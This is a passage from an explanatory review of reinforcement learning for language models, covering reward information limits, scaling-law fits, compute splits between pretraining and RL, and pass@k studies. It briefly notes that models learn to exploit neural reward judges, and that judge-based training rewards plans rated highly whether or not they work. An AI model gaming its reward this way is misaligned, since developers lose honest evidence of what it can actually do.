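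A tiny update could still have limited value if it helped only with the training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a bound on how much worse an update can do on new problems. An update that fits into C bits can't memorize the answers to far more than C problems, so if it does well on m training problems, it should do nearly as well on new ones of the same kind. The shortfall is at most roughly √(C ln 2 / 2m), ignoring smaller terms. For an update of 3,000 bits and 450,000 problems, that is about 5 percentage points. For a standard add-on with 3 million parameters of 16 bits each, the bound is about 600 percentage points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

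To get updates that small, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model by RL and then taught a heavily compressed copy to imitate it. The copy kept 84% to 97% of the trained model's accuracy. In math, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on new problems exceeded the base model's by 9% to 51%. The guarantee covers only problems drawn from the same distribution as the training set. It also concerns the size of the finished update, not how much information the rewards delivered during training. Nobody has shown that such compression works for much larger models.

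### What the bits are about

These experiments are consistent with the limit on information, but they show that it does not imply a limit on capability. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative reply to Ord and to a similar essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains why. Most of the information in pretraining has no bearing on whether a task succeeds. For example, pretraining adjusts the model to predict whether a programmer describing a bug will write "this crashes" or "this fails", though the choice doesn't matter for the repair. Ord concedes the point, giving the example of the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. A reward for passing the test concerns only the repair and the mistakes that this particular model makes.

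The reply goes too far in describing the reward bit as pure signal. An attempt can reach the right answer by luck, or fail because the model didn't put its answer in the required box. Pointless steps also get the same credit as useful ones in the same attempt. These errors average out only over many attempts. But Morris and colleagues explain that a model trained on worked solutions without scores has no such way to separate what matters from what doesn't, so it has to learn both.

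Another piece of evidence in the reply is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than RL, even though imitation provides a correction at every token. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rewards determined which attempts to imitate. The additional corrections therefore contain no more information about the task, and the method discards whatever the model could have learned from its failures.

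The number of bits a model needs depends on how often it already succeeds. If its success rate is p, picking out its successful attempts takes −log₂ p bits. That is 2.7 bits at R1-Zero's initial 15.6% on AIME and about 10 bits at 0.1%. A habit such as checking an answer before submitting it can raise the success rate on thousands of problems at once, so the model doesn't have to learn those bits separately for each problem. Even at Byrnes's made-up odds of 10⁻⁵⁰ for a random model, it would need only 166 bits, though it could not learn them from rewards because it would never succeed in practice.

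For a forecast, the limit matters more because it restricts where RL can begin than because it caps how good a model can become at a task. The reply accepts Patel's argument that pretraining must first bring the model to a reasonable success rate, and uses it to explain why developers now put so much work into *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the target tasks. Ordinary web pages contain few examples of an agent working through a long job with tools. Mid-training supplies these examples, and each token provides many bits of information. The model then succeeds often enough for rewards to be informative, and has less left to learn from the rewards.

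Ord also argues that RL succeeds by trading breadth for depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and its champion Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining on text about a wide range of subjects, by contrast, improved skills that nobody had targeted. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL grows, with gains concentrated in the areas that labs choose to train. The reply to Ord also predicts uneven abilities, but because the rewards cover few tasks, not because they carry few bits. On Ord's account, longer attempts would make models narrower even with a wide range of tasks, while on the reply's account, labs could make models broader by building more environments.

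Ord also writes in *How Well Does RL Scale* that the enormous increases in RL compute behind recent gains fit RL's poor information efficiency. They do fit, but the limit alone doesn't predict diminishing returns, because ten times as many attempts of the same length and success rate can provide ten times as many bits. On this account, returns diminish only if attempts get longer, success rates move away from 50%, or the new bits repeat what the model has already learned.

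### Getting more than one bit from an attempt

The simplest way to get more information from an attempt is to grade it on a finer scale. If a program has to pass ten tests, the number passed can take 11 values and carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. Ten independent yes/no criteria could carry 10 bits. In practice they carry less because good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, and adding the marks into a single total brings the maximum back to 3.5 bits. Rubrics are most useful where no exact check exists. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains that for many such tasks, developers have to construct a reward from the request and the response alone, without a checking program that the model can't easily manipulate.

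Step-by-step scoring, also called process reward, marks each step in the reasoning. The marks for twenty steps could carry up to 20 bits, and they also show where an attempt went wrong. But a judge, usually another neural network, has to decide whether unfinished reasoning is on the right track. DeepSeek kept such networks out of R1-Zero's reasoning training because models learn to exploit them.

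Many environments produce more information than the reward retains. When a program crashes, the computer reports the type of error, the line and the input that caused it, but ordinary RL reduces all this to a reward of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) use the error report in training. After the model's attempt, they show the same model its answer and the error message, then recompute the probability it assigns to each token of the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens that the error message made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely. The model therefore gets a correction at every token of a failed attempt, even when all its attempts fail.

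On a set of competitive programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with a strong version of DeepSeek's algorithm. The method matched that algorithm's final score with a quarter as many attempts. It also did better on average on science questions and tool use, where the environment returned only a score and the researchers showed the model one of its own correct answers instead of an error message. However, ordinary RL ended ahead on the biology questions. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related method. The model revises a failed answer after reading a critique, then learns to produce the better answer on the first attempt.

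These methods work only as well as the model can already interpret feedback. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation, because nothing trains the version of the model that sees the feedback to diagnose errors better. Hübotter and colleagues measured larger gains in larger models, which fits this account. This dependence is also another reason that better pretraining increases the gains from RL.

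The densest signal comes from a stronger model that grades every token of a weaker model's attempts. *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) cites results from the Qwen3 team, which used this method to raise a small model to 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 chip-hours. RL from a similar starting point reached 67.6% with 17,920 chip-hours. But token-level grading requires a teacher that already has the skill. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang et al., 2026) found that sparse rewards work best on models strong enough to discover better behavior, and that token-level grading is better suited to compressing that behavior into smaller models.

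The kind of planning a model learns also depends on where the extra information comes from. Error messages and test results show what happened when the code ran. A judge's marks show which steps a model trained largely on human writing rates as promising. They resemble the human ratings used to train the original ChatGPT. A lab that uses such judges to make long tasks practical will get more information from each attempt, but more of its training will reward plans the judge rates highly, whether or not they work.

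## Scaling experiments on open models

Researchers can measure how much a model improves when RL is scaled up tenfold by training an open model for longer and recording its score along the way. Ord's limit on the information in a reward does not determine this improvement. Between late 2025 and late 2026, several groups ran such experiments and fitted formulas to the results. Within a single setup, scores rise smoothly enough that the early part of a run predicts the later part fairly well, but the formulas give different predictions beyond the longest runs. Most of the studies took the pretrained model as given, though one, on chess, varied pretraining and RL together and estimated how best to divide compute between them.

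### A curve with a ceiling

The largest of these studies used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of which is an hour of work by one chip. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 math problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the researchers recorded the average pass rate, R. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

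R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- C is the RL compute so far, in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain.
- B is the steepness. A higher B means that the model makes most of its gain over a narrower range of compute.

Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of R₀ = 0.30, with a ceiling of A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours. Its pass rate is 0.327 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.45 after 10,000, 0.573 after 100,000 and 0.597 after a million. The first two tenfold increases each add 0.123, and the third adds only 0.024. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.597 after 100,000 GPU-hours instead of a million.

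The researchers tested the formula on a run of 100,000 GPU-hours by fitting the curve to the first 50,000. The later scores followed the curve closely, but this was an easier test than it sounds. With the published values for that run (A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the second half could add at most about three percentage points to the score. Chance differences between runs are not much smaller, since the fitted ceilings of three identical runs varied by up to 1.5 points either way.

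### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling in this formula depends on the model, the problems and the training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways. The last column of this table is calculated from their fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of eventual gain by 10,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 93% |
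| Longer attempts (up to 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 44% |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 46% |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 80% |

Longer attempts and larger batches slow the model's improvement at first but lead to better final performance. Among the first three runs, the standard recipe is ahead at 10,000 GPU-hours but ends up lowest. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used to pretrain the larger model, so it doesn't show which model needed less compute overall.

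Some of the changes that raised the ceiling were software details. The chips that generate the attempts run different code from the chips that train the model on them, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Calculating the last layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Another change affected tokens whose probability has shifted a lot since the model generated them. DeepSeek's formula stops learning from these tokens, while an alternative called CISPO keeps learning from them with a capped weight. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than a popular variant of DeepSeek's method.

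Other choices mostly affected speed. Having some chips keep generating attempts while others updated the model reduced idle time, so the model approached about the same ceiling sooner. Changing how rewards were rescaled, or how attempts of different lengths were averaged, had small effects.

The distinction between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed is less clear than this suggests. After combining the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, the researchers undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost none of these changes moved the ceiling by more than the margin of error. Even replacing CISPO with the older formula mainly lowered the steepness, from 2.01 to 1.77. One explanation is that several of the choices fix the same instabilities, so any one of them can be removed if the others remain. The unimproved method broke down after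 about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more and more attempts ran past the length limit before giving an answer. Instability in an early version of a training method can therefore be mistaken for a limit of RL itself.

The number of attempts per problem also determines where a run levels off. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured compute as the total number of attempts (problems per step × attempts per problem × steps) and varied the three factors while keeping the total fixed.

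The model improved quickly with small groups of attempts per problem but soon plateaued, and it kept improving for longer with larger groups. The best group size therefore rose with the budget. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best size stopped rising at 512 attempts, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. It stopped at a smaller number on problems that the model initially solved at most about 6% of the time.

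The second result is surprising because, on hard problems, a larger group of attempts is more likely to include both a success and a failure. At a success rate of 1%, going from eight attempts to 128 raises that chance from 8% to 72%. But many of the hard problems were so far out of reach that even large groups produced almost no successes, and the model gained more on average from frequent updates on the problems it could sometimes solve. When the researchers instead scored the model on whether at least one of four attempts succeeded, larger groups did better on the hard set.

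The best number of attempts per problem also depends on the size of the problem set. With 6,000 training problems, 512 attempts per problem was best at high budgets. With 500 problems, 256 was best, and at 512 the model's scores on new problems began to fall because it was fitting the training problems too closely.

### Straight lines, power laws and longer forecasts

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, fitted a formula without an adjustable ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 math problems, for a total of 63 trained models, and measured the fraction of 500 held-out problems that each got wrong. They call this fraction the test loss, L, and fitted it to a power law:

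log L = −k(N) log C + E(N)

Here C is compute, N is the number of parameters, and E(N) sets the starting level. The learning efficiency k determines how fast errors fall. If k were 0.1, for example, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 21% of the remaining errors. Larger models had higher efficiency, but with diminishing returns:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

A model with N₀ parameters has half the maximum efficiency, K_max. The researchers fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the 72-billion-parameter model's curve. The prediction accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters equally well. Efficiency rose little beyond 32 billion parameters, and when compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 72-billion one because it could be trained for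 more steps with the same compute.

Under this power law, errors fall toward zero as compute grows, which conflicts with the sigmoid's ceiling of 0.61 or 0.645. Khatri and colleagues showed how such a conflict can arise by fitting a power law to their own longest run. When they used the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they left out the scores before 5,000 GPU-hours, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The actual scores leveled off near 0.65, and the sigmoid gave 0.645 from both starting points. Tan and colleagues' runs may have ended before their models' scores leveled off.

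*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a straight line, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the observed scores well, and the better predictor of later scores varied by run and test. In one case, the fitted ceiling for a math test was 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, and the sigmoid's midpoint fell near the end of the fitted data. The model had been improving throughout, so the data did not determine a ceiling. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the sigmoid to theorem proving. The fitted ceiling changed by only 1.1% when the researchers dropped parts of the data, but they point out that nobody can observe the true ceiling and treat the fit as a supplement to long runs.

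The two curves agree over short ranges because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range. In the example with a ceiling of 0.60, the sigmoid's slope at its midpoint is 0.173 per tenfold increase in compute. Someone who had data only around 10,000 GPU-hours and extended that slope would predict 0.62 at 100,000 GPU-hours, which is above the ceiling, and 0.80 at a million. The sigmoid gives 0.573 and 0.597 at those two points.

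Another problem is that a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it has to level off on any fixed test, even if the model would still be improving quickly on harder problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) avoided this by using Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, which have no upper limit. The researchers trained small game-playing networks, not language models, on a space shooter called Starpilot and a survival game called Craftax. They ran every trained agent on the same set of game levels, counted the agent with the higher score on a level as having beaten the other, and calculated the ratings from these results.

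In runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 241 points per tenfold increase in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. The researchers then tested these fits on larger runs. At ten times the largest fitted budget, the predicted win rate was 5.8 percentage points too high in Starpilot and 6.4 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 11 points too high in both, so an agent as strong as predicted would have beaten the real one 61% of the time instead of half. Forecasts of the ordinary game score were much worse. Between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, agents of the recommended size gained 210 Elo points in Starpilot and 123 in Craftax. Both gains were below the fitted slopes, and the Craftax gain was only about half, even though Elo has no ceiling.

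In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Over this range, the agents learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more points, and stopped fighting enemies because they no longer needed to. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the smaller network pulled ahead because it could reuse the capacity it had devoted to fighting and saw more of the game for the same compute. They argue that no single scaling law is likely to hold for every environment. When language models are trained on many environments at once, a smooth overall curve could hide similar cases of one skill replacing another.

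### One law for pretraining and RL

A single RL curve is not enough to forecast RL's share, because a lab can spend the money on a better base model instead. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in chess. Chess suits this study because small models can learn it well enough to show clear differences, a program can check their moves exactly, and researchers can vary the amount of human play in the training data.

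The training had the same stages as for a language model:

1. The model learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess, with four tokens for each move.
2. It imitated examples of reasoning on chess puzzles. Each example listed several ways the game could continue, written as moves and not in words, and then gave the best one as the answer.
3. It attempted puzzles under DeepSeek's RL algorithm, with eight attempts per puzzle. It got a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

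For the joint analysis, the researchers trained models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, stopped pretraining at different points and ran RL from each, making 36 combinations. The RL runs covered 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Few of them came near a ceiling, so the researchers described each with a straight line against the logarithm of compute. They then looked for properties of the pretrained model that would predict the line's height and slope, and arrived at a joint law:

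R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the model solves on one attempt after RL, L is its pretraining loss on human games, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the compute spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference point of 10²⁰ FLOP, so f(L) is the score a model would reach with exactly that much RL, and g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. The fitted forms are:

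f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L)

g(N, T) = a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N

In this law, pretraining affects both the height and the slope of the line. For a pretraining loss of 0.50, f gives a score of 24% after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and for a loss of 0.45 it gives 43%. A separate, looser fit puts the same two models' scores before RL at about 10% and 17%, so RL adds about 14 points to the weaker model and 26 to the stronger one. Ten times as many pretraining tokens raised the slope, g, by about 1.7 percentage points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and ten times as many parameters raised it by roughly 1 point.

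RL also didn't erase the differences between base models. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and the score after RL rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰ (1 would mean the two rankings match perfectly). The researchers also fitted sigmoids for the smallest models, which did approach their ceilings. These ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

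To test the law, Shen and colleagues left out one run at a time, refitted the law to the other 35 and predicted the missing run. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. When they left out every 680-million-parameter model and predicted those models' results from the smaller ones, the error rose to 4.8 points. This last test is a more realistic guide to extrapolation, but it covers only a factor of 3.4 in model size.

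The law predicts how high a run's scores will be better than it predicts how they will change during the run. When given predicted losses, it did worse on the typical run than a flat line at that run's average score. The researchers explain that some runs barely improved, so small errors look large by comparison. When given measured losses, it followed the changes in the typical run reasonably well.

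A smaller experiment suggests that the pattern also holds outside chess. The researchers pretrained a language model of about a billion parameters on mostly mathematical text, then ran RL on math problems starting from 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. Because the experiment used only one model size, the researchers did not use it to derive the best split of compute between pretraining and RL.

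### How the best split changes with the budget

With a fixed compute budget, using more for RL leaves less for pretraining. In the chess experiments, pretraining was the better use of compute at small budgets, because extra RL did not make up for a weak starting point. As budgets grew, additional pretraining helped less, and the best split gave RL a larger share. In the best actual runs of the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of compute rose with budget from 5% to 32%.

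For other sizes, the researchers used the joint law to score many possible splits at total budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP. The best model size grows with the budget. The best RL share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice and about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did. The remaining compute followed the usual rules for dividing pretraining between model size and data. A broad range of splits comes within half a percentage point of the best score.

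At a 28% share, the chess models process about one token in RL for every four in pretraining. The same share would mean about 5.8 trillion rollout tokens for the 100-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens.

Part of the rise in RL's share comes from the form of the law. Pretraining loss can't fall below a floor, which the researchers put at 0.412 for these games, so f(L) can't exceed about 68%. The RL term is linear, with no maximum. The law therefore tends to shift compute toward RL as pretraining approaches its floor, even though real RL runs eventually level off too. The rise among the actual 20-million-parameter runs doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is better evidence for the direction of the trend than the fitted shares.

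Shen and colleagues measured the split in FLOP, but labs pay for chip-hours, and RL uses chips less efficiently. If each FLOP of RL costs three times as much as one of pretraining, the best share of *money* to spend on RL stays near 28%, while RL's share of FLOP falls to about 11%. The best share of money barely changes because the score depends on the logarithm of RL compute, so the higher price lowers the score by about the same amount however the money is split. Lambert's industry estimates of more than half are much higher, but they include experiments and apply to budgets at which nobody has measured the best split.

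The measured benefit of RL also depends on how success is scored. When Shen and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, RL barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. This result bears on whether RL adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

### From these runs to frontier training

The researchers applied the chess law to total budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP, about a twelve-thousandth of what pretraining that 100-billion-parameter model would take. ScaleRL's longest run, at 100,000 chip-hours, was much bigger than the chess runs, but xAI's cluster of 200,000 chips could supply that much in half an hour. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models. A chess model needs no general knowledge and has a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. All the chess models also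 learned to reason from examples generated by a 200-million-parameter model, so the smaller ones benefited from compute that their budgets don't include.

The tasks are narrow too. Apart from the games, nearly all the training was on math problems with answers a program can check, and the attempts were thousands of tokens long, not the million that Ord guesses for agents on long tasks. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, RL on math improved scores on other math tests, from grade-school problems to AIME, but barely helped with programming or science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on very hard math problems made a model forget how to solve easier ones, and that mixing in easy problems largely prevented this. How much RL will improve a general-purpose model depends on how many kinds of task developers train it on and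 how much each helps with the others, so it can't be determined from a single curve for math.

Khatri and colleagues trained one model on math and programming together. Both scores followed predictable curves, and the ceiling for math was 0.595, close to the 0.610 from training on math alone. This is encouraging for labs that want to add more kinds of task, but the experiment covered only two, both with answers that can be checked exactly.

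Most of these studies also kept the set of problems fixed and spent additional compute repeating it. Tan and colleagues found that a model could train on the same problems 25 times with no significant loss compared with fresh ones, but it overfitted at 100 repetitions. A frontier lab can keep adding harder problems and new environments, so its gains may not level off where these runs did. The fitted laws count only training compute and leave out the cost of making those environments.

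## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

When RL raises a model's score, the model may have learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or it may have become reliable at problems it already solved occasionally. If RL only makes a base model's rare successes common, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and labs will need better base models to get past that limit. If RL can also build abilities that the base model lacks, it could keep raising capability even if progress in pretraining slowed.

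### Success in k attempts

Researchers usually try to tell these cases apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256) is 1 − 0.995²⁵⁶, or about 72%. If RL then raises the success rate to 60%, the model will usually solve the problem on the first attempt, but RL has only made it more reliable at something the base model could already do given enough attempts.

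If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.03%, and RL has almost nothing to reward. If all 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training run had been on problems this hard, about five would have succeeded.

When pass@k is averaged over many problems, one model can score higher at small k and another at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. After RL, it solves each of 60 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%. The base model overtakes the RL-trained one at about 46 attempts.

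### Base models that overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossings like this in real models. For math, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their RL-trained versions. The RL-trained versions scored higher on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The researchers saw the same pattern in programming and in math problems with pictures.

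One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems. The tests used 821 other problems from the same collection and MATH500, an easier set.

| RL steps | Competition, pass@1 | Competition, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
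| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Single-attempt accuracy kept rising while pass@256 on the competition problems fell by five points. On MATH500, pass@256 rose by a point before it fell. Some of the drop may come from repeating problems, since 450 steps of 128 problems amount to about 29 passes through the training set.

Results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that the base model did not, and failed four that the base model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems.

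Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current RL methods can achieve. Even if they are right, RL has room to more than double single-attempt accuracy on the competition problems without adding any new ability. The base model solved 69% of them within 256 attempts, while none of the six RL algorithms they tried raised single-attempt accuracy much above 28%.

### Training for longer

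Nvidia's ProRL researchers (2025) argued that RL lets a model solve problems it previously couldn't if training runs for long enough. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several methods meant to keep it exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference copy used to limit the model's drift. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), including four of the ProRL researchers, tested the resulting models with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

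Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL's model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside math, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the RL-trained model only 30%. ProRL's model kept its lead on three types of puzzle up to the largest number of attempts tested. Larger models changed less. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, solved 16 questions that its starting model never solved and failed on 23 that its starting model solved.

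Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 47% chance that it will solve the question in only one of two sets of 8,192 attempts. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain the gap between 48 and 175. A more serious limitation is that ProRL's starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, which acquired much of its reasoning through RL. The comparison therefore measures what further RL adds to skills that partly came from RL.

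Agents may gain more from RL. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of rounds in which an agent could use its tools. The RL-trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts. Imitation training on matched data had the opposite effect and put some tasks out of reach. On math, by contrast, Wu and colleagues had found that imitation maintained or widened the range of solvable problems on all six benchmarks, while RL with the same base model and dataset narrowed it on four. Zhai and Shao's explanation for the agent results is that an agent can build on what its tools return, and a base model that uses this information poorly can't make up for it with more attempts.

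### Lucky guesses and usable abilities

Guessing inflates pass@k when answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve a given problem 64% of the time within 1,024 attempts and almost always within 8,192. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues measured 93.3% for the starting model and 83.3% for the first version of ProRL's model, both lower than random guessing would score. The starting model may have scored ten points higher only because its wrong answers were more varied, and Wu and colleagues did find that RL made some models' final answers more uniform.

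*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) accounts for guessing by counting an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RL beat its base model at every number of attempts (k) up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the same RL-trained model solved fewer AIME 2024 problems than its base model at large k when only the answer counted.

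Guessing can't explain all of the base models' correct answers, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it solved in under 5% of attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid. Base models also overtook RL-trained ones in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

A correct answer that appears once in hundreds of attempts is also of little use unless there is a way to identify it. If a program can check answers, a developer can keep sampling until one passes. That takes 200 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.5%, and fewer than two at 60%.

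Making a model more reliable at individual steps can let it complete long tasks that it previously could not. Suppose a job has ten independent steps and fails if any of them fails. If each step succeeds 0.5% of the time, the job succeeds about once in 10²³ attempts, which is effectively never. If RL raises each step's success rate to 60%, the job succeeds about once in 165 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is then 79%, so further RL has successful attempts to reward. An RL run that only amplifies existing skills can therefore make it possible for the next run to train on a longer task.

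### Combining known skills

Researchers have also studied whether RL can teach a model to combine separate skills, mostly using invented tasks so they can control what the model has already seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model several functions that transform strings of text. Once it knew f and g, RL taught it to work out g(f(x)), a combination it had not seen. The skill carried over to longer chains of functions and to a different task for which the model knew only the individual operations. Next-token training on the same data achieved none of this. Yuan and colleagues argue that the pessimistic pass@k results hold only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

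RL taught the model to combine functions only when the training problems required it. After training on single functions, the model got better at those but still failed at combinations. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of math problems, reports a similar failure. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill but usually failed on problems that needed both, and they scored near zero on problems that required a new strategy. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), RL on individual operations did not reliably help with combined tasks, whereas RL on combined tasks greatly improved those and usually helped with the individual operations too. Many of the negative results may therefore reflect the choice of training problems more than a limit of RL.

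The benefit extends beyond the combinations in the training set. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary RL, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and build expressions with unfamiliar structures, although some lopsided structures remained difficult.

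All of this depends on the model occasionally producing a complete solution. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Small models learned each operation separately, some also saw worked examples of the two combined, and then all of them trained with the same RL procedure on sequences of two to four operations. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

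| Training before RL | pass@1 before and after RL | pass@64 before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly but learned nothing from RL because it never got a whole sequence right. After training on a hundred examples that combined operations, it got some sequences right, and RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1. Google's Gemma-3-1B rose from 0% to 48% without any such examples, but Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which gave RL enough successes to build on.

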